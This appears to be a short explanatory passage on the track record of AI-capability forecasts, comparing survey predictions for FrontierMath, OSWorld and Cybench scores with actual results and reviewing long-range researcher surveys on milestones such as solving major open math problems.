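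One-year forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and models scored 82%. All the errors were underestimates, but most were small enough that a one-year target based on these forecasts would have been reasonable.

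AI researchers' long-range forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a mixed record. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers about six years later and judged that, overall, the researchers had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was far less accurate on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
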